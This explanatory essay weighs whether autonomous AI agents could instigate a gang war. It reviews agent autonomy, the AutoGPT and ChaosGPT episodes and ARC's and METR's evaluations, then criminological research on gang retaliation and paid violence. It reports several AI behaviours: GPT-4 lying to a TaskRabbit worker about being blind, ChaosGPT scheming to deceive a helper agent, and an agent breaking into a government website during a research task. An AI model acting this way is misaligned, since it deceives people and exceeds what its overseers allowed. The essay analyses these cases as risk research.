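# Could an AI agent start a gang war? Capability, motive and resources in autonomous AI agents

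## What does it mean for an AI agent to act toward a goal?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act toward a goal and react to the results. A language model on its own only produces text, but as an agent it can search the web, run programs, send email or spend money, and continue for many steps without a person choosing each one. People use agents mostly to write software, but they suit almost any job that someone can do from a computer. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio cited AutoGPT, an early agent, as evidence that language models with little agency of their own could become goal-driven systems.

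An AI agent might lack the skill to cause serious harm in the physical world, for example by starting a gang war. It might have the skill but no money, accounts or helpers. Or it might have all of these and never try. People often fail to distinguish these possibilities, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one chunk at a time. The rest of the agent is the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the scaffold as converting information from the outside world into input for the model, and the model's output into actions.

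Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest train from Leeds to Bristol on Friday and email the times. The harness assembles a text that contains the request, a description of each tool and any rules. The model responds with a line that specifies a tool and how to use it, such as a web search for fares. The harness checks that line against the rules, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then receives the longer text and proposes the next step, which might be to open one of the pages or, if the search found nothing, to try another. This continues until the model produces a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

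Definitions differ on how much of this an agent needs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act as an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email and a command line, also requires planning and acting over multiple iterations. Iteration matters a lot in a long project because it lets the agent find out that a step failed and try another.

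The goal is a piece of text in the model's input, alongside everything the agent has read since, and the model's training shapes what it does with that text. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use a modest test, under which a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict its behaviour. If the agent keeps coming back to train fares after dead links and error messages, we can predict what it will do next by assuming it is trying to find a cheap train. That is enough for it to count as acting toward a goal, whether or not it has desires or is conscious.

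### Autonomy comes in degrees

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement. Its five levels are defined by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives it feedback and direction. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

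Even near the top of that scale, people still supply a good deal:

- The goal. Someone types a request, or another agent passes one on.
- The tools. Without an email tool a model cannot send an email, however well it writes one.
- Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and accounts. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped of its own accord, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access.
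- Money, both for whatever the agent buys and for the computing time that every turn of the loop uses up.
- Permission. Another 11% of Claude Code's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Loris Degioanni, technology chief of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* (2026) that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps that people left in their instructions. That seems right about where agents get their freedom to act, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because every instruction leaves gaps.

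The autonomy people grant an agent also differs from the autonomy it could use. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Around the same time, the evaluation group METR estimated that one Claude model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's figures measure how long the model runs, while METR's measures how long the job would take a human, but Anthropic reads them together as a sign that users give agents less autonomy than they could handle. Both measures have very likely risen since.

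Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built. Some human involvement was found in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where it would matter most. Having a human in the loop may also reduce risk very little. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. If the user only has to click to approve, the two agents pose similar risks.

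An agent's autonomy is separate from its skill. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a far more capable one may have to ask permission before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for how organisations should govern agents, treats capability as only one factor in deciding how much autonomy an agent gets. *Agents of Chaos* shows what can go wrong when agents have more autonomy than they can handle. Its agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

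### Capability, resources and propensity

Suppose a model is asked to write a threatening letter to somebody's neighbour. It writes good thrillers, so it could write the letter, but it refuses. A second model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes the letter at once and agrees to send it, but its harness includes no email account and no money for postage. No letter arrives in either case, but different changes could alter the outcome. The first model might give in if the request were cleverly reworded, whereas the second needs only the password to an email account.

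The first model has the capability but lacks the propensity, which is the tendency to behave in a given way in a given situation. The second model has both but lacks resources.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a model as capable of something, roughly, if it would usually succeed at it if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. The idea comes from a line of thought in philosophy, going back to G. E. Moore, that explains human abilities in the same way. On this view, saying that a person can swim means that they would swim if they chose to.

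The conditional needs some changes for a language model. One success is not enough, since a program that prints random characters would eventually print a convincing threat. A coincidentally correct answer shouldn't count either. A model instructed to answer "Paris" to every question will get the capital of France right without using any geography. So success is evidence of a capability only if the best explanation of the output is that the model was directing it at the task. A tester can check this by varying the question. The answer should change if the question is about Spain instead of France, but not if the question is only reworded. A model that directs its output at a task is "trying" in a thin sense that requires no will or intention. Finally, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so the claim has to be that its attempts reliably succeed under some suitable set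 of conditions.

All of this sits behind an "if", which is why it leaves propensity open. For deliberate harm one can write:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Capability and resources determine an agent's chance of succeeding at a goal if it tries. Its propensity to try can be close to zero even when that chance is close to one. Training a model to refuse mostly lowers its propensity. The skill usually survives, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

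In practice the factors are hard to measure separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that it lacked the skill. Asking a model what it would do is also different from observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a short question in which a company's AI learns that a replacement is coming and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. They point out that an agent in that position would actually receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office chatter and one cheerful email about a new model. It would have to work out for itself what the email meant, and it could act on what it learned. They concede that how well answers predict behaviour is still an open empirical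 question, but the difference between the two situations is a good reason to trust records of what agents did over what models say they would do.

Some safety researchers divide the question into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines means as the harmful actions agents could take, motive as whether they might attempt them, and opportunity as whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards. METR used these categories to assess whether agents inside four large AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

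Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the means are the most likely to stop holding, since models keep improving. Arguments from opportunity hold only while the controls work. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments to depend mostly on motive.

Resources fit awkwardly into this scheme. A password is part of an agent's means, but whether the agent has one depends on access controls, which Delaney and colleagues put under opportunity. Resources are worth keeping separate because they can grow during a task, while a model's skills stay mostly fixed. As its resources grow, so can its reachable capability, meaning what it could do after acquiring what it lacks.

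### Where a harmful goal could come from

The simplest way for an AI agent to get the goal of starting a gang war is for a person to give it that goal. Bengio noted that if people can set an AI's goals in ordinary language, almost anyone can give it a nefarious one. The obstacles are the model's own refusal and any filters and monitoring around it.

An agent can also take a harmful step to complete an innocent task. Bengio calls such an intermediate step a subgoal or instrumental goal. Live Science reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending ran into obstacles and broke into an Australian government website. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and some of the tasks had faults that made the intended route difficult or impossible. No one had asked for the harmful step in either case.

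An agent can also take on goals from someone other than its operator. Everything an agent reads goes into the model's input along with its instructions, so text in an email or a web page can work as a new order, a trick known as prompt injection. Goals can also come from other agents. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, as an agent's user. Along a chain of agents, it may become hard to tell which person, if any, wanted the result.

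Last, an agent might form the goal itself, without a request or another task that led to it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists five motives to test for: curiosity beyond what the agent may explore, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism toward AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth. None of these is a desire for gang violence. An agent with one of them might conceivably choose a gang war as a means to something else, but an agent that wanted one for its own sake looks like the least plausible case.

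Real cases will mix these origins. If someone orders an agent to drive a rival shop out of business and the agent decides to use threats, the agent has chosen a criminal way to pursue the person's hostile goal. An agent can also cause harm by accident, without any harmful goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" only for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent, and classifies harm as a mistake if it depends on facts the system didn't have. For example, an agent could help start a fight without having that goal if it forwarded a rude joke between two groups that it didn't know were feuding.

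### Why a gang war is a useful test

Starting a gang war, unlike designing a pathogen, takes no rare technical knowledge, so a lack of expertise is not the obvious obstacle. The difficulty is in the kinds of work agents have practiced least. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. A coding agent can change its files directly, and if a change breaks something, it can usually undo it and try again.

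An agent has no body, so other people would have to commit any violence. They have their own reasons for acting or not acting, and the agent cannot reset them after a failed attempt. It would also have to maintain its plan, contacts and accounts for weeks, whereas in Anthropic's study only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes.

The loop would also run into trouble because it depends on feedback. When a coding agent makes a mistake, a failed test can reveal it within seconds, but no automatic check exists for a gang war. Three weeks in, the agent might read about a shooting in the local news and be unable to tell whether its messages had anything to do with it.

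## What did AutoGPT and ChaosGPT actually do?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time, along with a long document on the model's risks, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The *System Card* briefly describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that ran early versions of GPT-4 in a loop to see whether such a program, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more money and set up copies of itself. The early versions were ineffective at both. About two weeks after the release, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, put a program online that let anyone run GPT-4 in a loop. He called it Auto-GPT, now usually written AutoGPT.

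Richards got part of the idea from ARC. *Managing risks of our own work*, a note by the ARC Evals team behind the tests, cites a written exchange in which he said the system card had inspired him. The team, which became METR at the end of 2023, thought someone would have built a similar program soon anyway.

### AutoGPT's loop

The blogger thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, and Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, describe a cycle that went roughly like this:

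1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and some goals, such as "compare the prices of garden sheds" and "save the results in a file".
2. The model breaks the goals into a list of tasks and puts them in order of priority.
3. The model takes a task from the list. It writes out its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism, and then a command, such as a web search for sheds.
4. The program runs the command. By default, the user has to approve each one.
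5. The program stores the result. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AutoGPT kept older material in a file or database and brought back whatever seemed relevant to the current step.
6. The model receives the result, adds new tasks to the list if necessary, and goes back to step 3.

Users could skip the approvals by turning on "continuous mode". Auto-GPT's developers advised against this in their documentation because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". They also offered a mode that ran everything on the older, weaker GPT-3.5 for people without access to GPT-4.

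A similar project, BabyAGI, appeared at almost the same time. According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their startups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. His prototype was simpler than AutoGPT and at first took no actions. It could list "email the supplier" as a task and write a response to it, but it could not send the email. Other developers soon made versions that could act.

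AutoGPT became the most popular project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products and debugging software. In mid-April thezvi wrote, with some exaggeration, that AutoGPT had accomplished "absolutely nothing". He acknowledged that some people found it useful for market research, but said most of the successes he had seen were things GPT-4 could do without AutoGPT.

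### ChaosGPT's run

On 5 April 2023, according to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of a modified AutoGPT running. The channel's anonymous owner had given the agent five goals, which IFLScience listed: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The owner also supplied the motives, writing into the third goal that the AI enjoyed chaos and assigning the agent the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". So the run is no evidence that a language model would come up with such goals by itself.

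The owner switched on continuous mode. The agent first proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans. It then made a plan, quoted by Futurism, to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article on the results, and work out how to include the weapons in its long-term planning. The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. The agent next proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

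ChaosGPT also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) recounts that ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. That failed too, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

When Vice reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One called humans destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them, and the other asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got a Tsar Bomba. The video showed tools for browsing the web, reading and writing files, running code and communicating with other GPT agents, but none for opening a Twitter account, so the owner probably opened it.

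Later the agent gave priority to manipulation, reasoning that influence over people was easier to get than its other goals and would help it reach them. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent intended to manipulate people only within the law. To do this, it announced on Twitter that humanity had to be destroyed and offered rewards to anyone who accepted its superiority. The account eventually passed 7,000 followers, but press coverage could easily explain that, and no one is known to have acted on its behalf.

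Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. IFLScience and Futurism repeated the general description of AutoGPT as a GPT-4 program, which is weak evidence about this particular run. The Decoder stated specifically that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface. I think GPT-3.5 is more likely, though no outsider seems to have checked.

The rest of the story has the same problem, because the evidence consists of videos and tweets by the owner, who chose what to show. In a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster doubted that the program was still running, pointing out that it was just a copy of AutoGPT and would stop when someone turned off the laptop.

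### Why these agents failed

Most of the failures that users reported came from a lack of capability. Agents got stuck in loops, wandered off the subject, left work half-finished, planned badly over long stretches and repeated their own mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how much these problems mattered on two sets of fairly ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Correct purchases in a simulated shop (50 requests) | Household tasks completed in a text game (134 games) |
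|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |

A purchase counted only if the product, options and price all matched the request. A simple rule that always bought the first item in the search results succeeded 6% of the time. If ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, it used a model that made the right purchase about one time in eight.

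Long tasks make this worse because errors accumulate. If each step works 95% of the time and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 50-step task about 8% of the time. AutoGPT's written self-criticism was meant to help with recovery, but the same model wrote both the plan and the criticism, so it could easily miss the same mistake twice.

Weak memory is harder to classify. The database belonged to the harness, so developers could partly fix the problem without changing the model. But the model also had to notice when an old result mattered and use it properly, so I would call weak memory a capability failure of the whole agent.

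Money was a simpler constraint. AutoGPT's developers wrote that a full day of work on the project could easily cost $20 in OpenAI fees, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was running up a large bill by accident. The agents also depended on OpenAI's servers, since the open model in Yang and colleagues' test could not write its commands in the right format. ChaosGPT had a search engine, some files and a Twitter account. It had no evident source of money and no access to anything dangerous, and its one attempt to recruit a helper failed. A more capable model with the same resources would have written better tweets but would still have lacked weapons.

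Safeguards did surprisingly little. The owner turned off the approval step, AutoGPT's main built-in safeguard, and the main agent went along with its role. Only the helper refused, and its refusal was very weak evidence of what the main agent would do. If both ran on GPT-3.5, the same model pursued the goal in one conversation and declined to help with it in another, which illustrates why propensity has to be judged in a particular situation.

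ChaosGPT had a harmful goal and permission to act on it, but lacked nearly everything else it needed. It lacked so much that we can't tell from its failure which missing piece mattered most. ARC's tests are more useful here because the researchers supplied some of the pieces themselves.

### What ARC found

The best-known of those tests involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. OpenAI summarised it in five bullet points. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

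ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which reproduces much of the log, shows how much help the model had:

- The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it.
- The prompt told it what to do, which was to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs.
- GPT-4 had no browser. A researcher did the clicking and typing on its instructions, was forgiving when they were unclear, and described each page in text.

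The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. A researcher then deleted the model's text and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker and asked for help. The worker solved one puzzle, the site produced a second, and the worker then asked the question about robots.

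GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It also wrote the job description, offered $20, and afterwards gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it submitted the second answer, and the researcher ended the test before GPT-4 had logged in.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, argued that having a person act as the browser made little difference to ARC's conclusions because a proper browsing tool was clearly on the way. She was right about the tool, which existed by the time of the interview. The hint seems more important to me, because it supplied a piece of reasoning that the model had just failed to produce, and a better browser wouldn't have fixed that. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could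 deceive someone in a chat, but not that it could manage a project that depended on other people.

Later in 2023 ARC Evals published a more careful study. The team built four agents similar to AutoGPT, using GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and tested them on 12 tasks that an AI system might need to do to survive and spread without human help. This time researchers didn't help agents that got stuck, though they did step in to get around refusals. The tasks ranged from finding information in a file to retraining an open model to handle longer texts. The tasks in between included making a phone call through an online service and installing a language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but made some progress on harder ones.

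In one failed phishing task, a GPT-4 agent had to trick a student into giving up a university password. The student was a volunteer, and the researchers did not let the agent send anything to people outside their organisation. The agent researched a different person with the same name and used what it found in its email. It made an unconvincing login page, then got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting site, so the page never went online.

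Barnes had noticed something similar in the earlier tests. GPT-4 could describe a phishing campaign in detail, but its plans resembled a blog post warning potential victims, and it would try to send the email before building the website the email linked to. ChaosGPT's plan to write an article about nuclear weapons seems to show the same weakness. The model could write knowledgeably about the subject but had trouble turning that knowledge into a sequence of actions that fitted its own situation.

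ARC Evals concluded that casual users of GPT-4 or Claude probably could not create dangerous autonomous agents. It did not treat the results as an upper limit, because the researchers could not fine-tune the models (train them further on the tasks) and the harness made a large difference. The released version of GPT-4 also completed three more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI had not aimed its additional training at this kind of work.

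### Harmless toy or early warning?

Many people who watched ChaosGPT found it funny. Someone posted the video in AutoGPT's chat group with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter disagreed. Futurism was pleased that the program achieved so little and thought the human motives behind it were more worrying than anything it had done.

Sarah Constantin, in an essay thezvi discussed at length, made a serious argument for not worrying much. She agreed that a powerful goal-driven AI could be an existential risk, but denied that a wrapper around a language model was a step toward one. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stayed fixed as its picture of the world changed. She did not expect either in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. In thezvi's view, a few years of tinkering by the whole internet could produce a wrapper that kept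 an agent on its goal about as well as a human stays on theirs. He also expected an understanding of cause and effect to come as models improved generally.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm. But it took ChaosGPT as a warning that if someone eventually builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask for it, however many others would refuse. ChaosGPT's first video appeared six days after AutoGPT's release, so someone had asked AutoGPT to cause harm within a week.

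Thezvi called AutoGPT harmless for the time being and wanted people to experiment with it. He was worried about an "agent overhang", in which models keep getting more capable while nobody turns them into agents, until someone does and a very capable agent appears all at once. He argued that if people were going to build agents anyway, it was better to start with weak ones and learn from their failures. But work on weak agents also teaches people how to build stronger ones, which is partly why ARC Evals had already held back full transcripts of its tests.

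I think the people who laughed were right about the agents of 2023, but some of them were wrong to treat the failures as proof that the whole approach couldn't work. The loop could stay much the same while the model inside it improved. METR later estimated, according to Understanding AI, that GPT-4 could handle tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes, and that a model from February 2026 could handle tasks that take about 12 hours.

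Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, said that "the ultimate test for an LLM agent is to make money." Earnings are hard to fake, and money buys most of the other things an agent might lack. This test was also close to AutoGPT's original purpose of developing a business idea and carrying it out. AutoGPT's developers admitted that it might do badly in real business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

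Thezvi wanted to add conditions. The agent should cover its own costs, preferably by legal means, and its profits should not be limited to a small amount, because an agent that could reinvest its earnings might keep gaining resources. He also asked how much direction the agent had needed at the start. One of his readers thought the source of the money mattered too. The reader wrote that an agent that profited from small price differences between markets would be only a little alarming, but one that made money by changing what people did would be a much bigger warning.

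## What would starting a gang war require?

To start a gang war, an agent would have to change how other people behave, and the change would have to last after the agent stopped sending messages. Those people already have friends and enemies, and reputations to protect. Criminologists often define a street gang as a lasting, street-based youth group whose identity includes involvement in illegal activity, so members care about the group's standing as well as their own.

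A single attack needs only one person willing to carry it out. A reprisal requires the victim's gang to decide whom to blame and hit back. In a war, both gangs have their own reasons to keep retaliating for weeks or months. An outsider could pay for the first attack but would have to rely on the gangs for the rest.

### How often one killing leads to another

*Murder by Structure* (Papachristos, 2009) uses Chicago police records to map which gangs killed members of which others. The city had 931 murders in 1994, and 284 of them involved a gang member as victim or offender. The map shows each of the 48 gangs as a point and each killing as an arrow from the killer's gang to the victim's. Only about 7% of the possible connections existed, so most gangs had killed nobody from most other gangs that year.

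Killings between two gangs often went both ways. In 36 pairs of gangs, each had killed a member of the other. Papachristos compared this with 5,000 simulated networks that kept the number of people each gang killed and lost but shuffled which gangs killed which. The simulations averaged about 15 such pairs.

He also found that 45% of 466 murders in 1996 and 1997 were followed within six months by a killing in the opposite direction. That is a high rate, but more than half of the murders drew no murder in return during that time. The rate for murders between gangs must have been somewhat higher, because the 466 include victims who belonged to no gang, and gangs rarely avenged them.

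If every killing had a 45% chance of provoking a retaliatory killing, only about 4% of killings would begin a chain of at least four retaliations. Real feuds are less regular, since the chance of retaliation depends heavily on who is involved and what has happened between them before. But the calculation shows that an attack can easily fail to start a war, even in a city with a lot of gang violence.

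### Why some rivalries last

Money explains little of this violence. Among the gang-related murders of 1994 whose motive Papachristos could determine, 98% began as arguments over things like insults and reputation, compared with 67% of other murders. He argues that a gang's reputation helps protect it. If a gang doesn't answer an attack, other gangs may decide it is weak, and some may attack it too. Drawing on the criminologist Scott Decker, among others, he says a gang's honour depends on sticking together and fending off threats. An insult to one member therefore involves the whole gang, and members who would rather stay out of the fight may feel they have no choice.

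The resulting conflicts persist even as the gangs' members change. Papachristos compared the maps for 1994, 1998 and 2002 and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.56, although many members must have left, gone to prison or died in the meantime. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *The Diffusion of Lethal and Nonlethal Violence in Gang Networks* summarizes work on Chicago and Boston and describes a gang's past conflicts as one of the most robust predictors of its future ones.

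However, these patterns do not always last. The 2002 map of Hispanic gangs no longer resembled the earlier ones, and Papachristos suggested that police action against the largest of these gangs, the Latin Kings, might be the reason.

An outsider would find it very hard to make enemies of two gangs that had no quarrel, because gang wars are sustained mostly by a shared history that nobody can create online. If two gangs already hate each other, a small provocation might be enough to start a war. But their own members provoke the other side all the time, and most of those provocations don't start one.

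### Most online threats stay online

An AI agent would have to work mainly through messages, and gang members already send each other many hostile ones. The sociologist Forrest Stuart spent two years with 60 young men from five gang factions on Chicago's South Side and went through each day's posts with them. According to Stanford News' *Gang-associated youth avoid violence by acting tough online, Stanford sociologist finds* (2019), most of the challenges he saw never led to violence offline.

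Some threatening posts were meant to prevent violence. A young man whom Stuart calls Tevin borrowed a pistol, posed with it, and posted the photos over a week so that rivals would think he was armed for longer than he was. Another, Junior, posted aggressively to keep rivals away while he tried to sort out his life, and a court extended his probation because of the posts.

Stuart's subjects knew they exaggerated and assumed that their rivals did too, so a threat from an unknown account is very weak evidence of anything. An agent could send a thousand such threats, but people used to bluffing would probably discount the thousandth at least as much as the first.

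Some online disputes do end in violence. *Code of the Tweet* (Stuart, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of challenge and finds that some are more likely than others to provoke physical retaliation. The most likely kind began with a filmed, in-person confrontation, which an agent could not carry out by itself. *Social Media and Retaliatory Violence* (2023), a review of the research, also describes British findings that gang members with a reputation on the street tended to back up their online words with fights. These results are compatible with Stuart's. Most hostile posts can be harmless while a few are very dangerous, and outsiders have difficulty telling them apart.

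*When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers* (Patton, Pyrooz and colleagues, 2019) gives a good idea of how hard it is to start a gang war. The researchers drew on ten years of combined research experience in violent neighbourhoods to pick 15 posts by a gang-involved Chicago teenager that they considered potentially threatening or aggressive. They showed the posts to young men who lived in violent parts of the city and scored the responses from 0, for letting off steam, to 3, for a direct threat. Only seven of the 15 posts averaged more than 1.

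Participants disagreed even about the post with the highest score, which announced a shooting. In 70% of responses they read it as a direct threat, but some participants thought it was posturing or a rap lyric. One dismissed it because he believed he knew the song. The post also referred to a rival area by a street name spelled backwards, which a stranger could easily miss. The study measured how people read posts, not what they would have done next. But if young men from the same city disagree about whether a message is a threat or a song, its sender can't have much control over how a gang will take it.

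### Violence ordered from strangers

Messages accompanied by money are more worrying. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence-as-a-service" for serious violence that people carry out on demand, often for someone they know only online. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes young people who threaten, assault or kill for a fee, on instructions from people who may be far away. Europol set up a task force called GRIMM in April 2025 to deal with this kind of violence.

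Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the taskforce's first six months. After a year there had been 280, and investigators in 11 countries had identified more than 1,400 people and 14,000 accounts linked to the violence-as-a-service trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). One fugitive is suspected of directing killings in Germany from abroad.

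People who never go near a crime scene already get others to commit violence for them, so an AI agent's lack of a body does not settle whether it could start a gang war. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Child soldiers of Europe* describes a shooter in Hamburg who apparently had no links to the city's underworld and came only for the job. OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) reports that Swedish networks were linked to at least 25 violent acts in Denmark in about two months, and that some offers to minors reached €20,000.

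They usually have a lot of help, though. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the first 193 arrests by role:

| Role | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 |
| Perpetrators, who carried out or planned the violence | 63 |
| Enablers | 40 |
| Instigators | 6 |

Nearly two thirds of those arrested were recruiters or enablers, who stood between the person who wanted the violence and the person meant to commit it. That may be because police find recruiters easier to catch than instigators. NL Times' *Violence as a service* reports that Andy Kraag, who leads the task force, has said the people giving the orders often remain unscathed. Even so, the figures suggest that these networks have more than "messages and money". They also have people who will vouch for a job, and a reputation for paying and for punishing those who let them down.

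The arrest figures don't show how often an order succeeds. We would also need to know how many offers young people ignored, how many recruits took the money and disappeared, and how many lost their nerve. The problem's growth is also hard to measure. Kraag told ABC News in June 2026 that it was "spreading like wildfire", and he may be right, but a new task force will find more cases partly because it is looking for them.

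An agent's task would also differ from what these networks do. In the cases Europol describes, criminal networks hire strangers to serve their own interests, including in conflicts they already have. If an outsider paid for an attack to set two other gangs against each other, the victim's gang might blame the wrong people or no one at all.

Europol also makes a much bolder prediction in *EU SOCTA 2025*, its four-yearly assessment of organised crime, that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", as SpaceDaily reported. Europol expected this technology to emerge, but did not base its prediction on any AI-controlled network that police had found.

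Aguilar Antonio (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks*, likewise presents complex crimes by unsupervised agents as a projected "mature phase". The examples are managing cryptocurrency wallets, attacking exchanges and manipulating financial markets, all of which happen on computers, where an agent can act directly and see the results. An AI-run fraud business therefore seems much more plausible than an AI-run street gang, and evidence of such a business would be weak evidence that an AI could run a gang.

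### Five conditions

Put together, the research suggests at least five things that would have to be true for an outsider to start a gang war:

1. Two gangs have a rivalry that is ready to turn violent.
2. The people whom the outsider needs to influence believe what it tells them.
3. The outsider understands the local situation well enough to predict how people will react.
4. Somebody is willing to commit violence, and others are willing to continue it.
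5. Police, mediators or doubters within the gangs do not stop it early on.

Credibility may be the hardest of these to get. In the summer of 2003, Papachristos observed a feud within the Almighty Vice Lord Nation, an alliance of Chicago gangs. One of its founders, whom he calls Slick, had come out of prison and said he was dismayed by the violence. Slick called for a truce and tried to set up a board of directors to settle disputes. Other leaders took this as an attempt to put them under his command, and the war that followed included several shootings and at least two killings. It died down only after an attempt on Slick's life left him paralysed.

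Slick had a famous name, decades of history with these people and an apparently peaceful message, and he still badly misjudged how they would take it. His call for a truce contributed to a war because of who he was and what the other leaders feared he wanted. An anonymous account asking for the same truce would probably have got no reaction. An agent could learn local names and slang from public posts, but that would not give it a place in the alliance.

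The fifth condition gets harder to meet the longer a conflict has to last. For more than a year, Papachristos followed two men who worked with Chicago gang members and mediated their disputes. Every week he saw gang members tell the two men about quarrels and ask them to calm things down. The men usually carried messages back and forth, but sometimes they stood between people or urged them to put down their guns. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that repeated retaliation also gives police more chances to notice a dispute and respond.

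These defences have gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Social media fuels community violence. Prevention needs an upgrade* argues that most community groups lack the training and tools to work online as well as on the street. A mediator who knows everyone on the block might not see a rumour spreading through private messages. But if they hear about it, they can ask people face to face, which could expose a false story that depends on nobody checking it.

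A simple sum shows what it means to need all five conditions. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of being met, and that they are independent, so that meeting one makes no difference to the others. The chance of meeting all five is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

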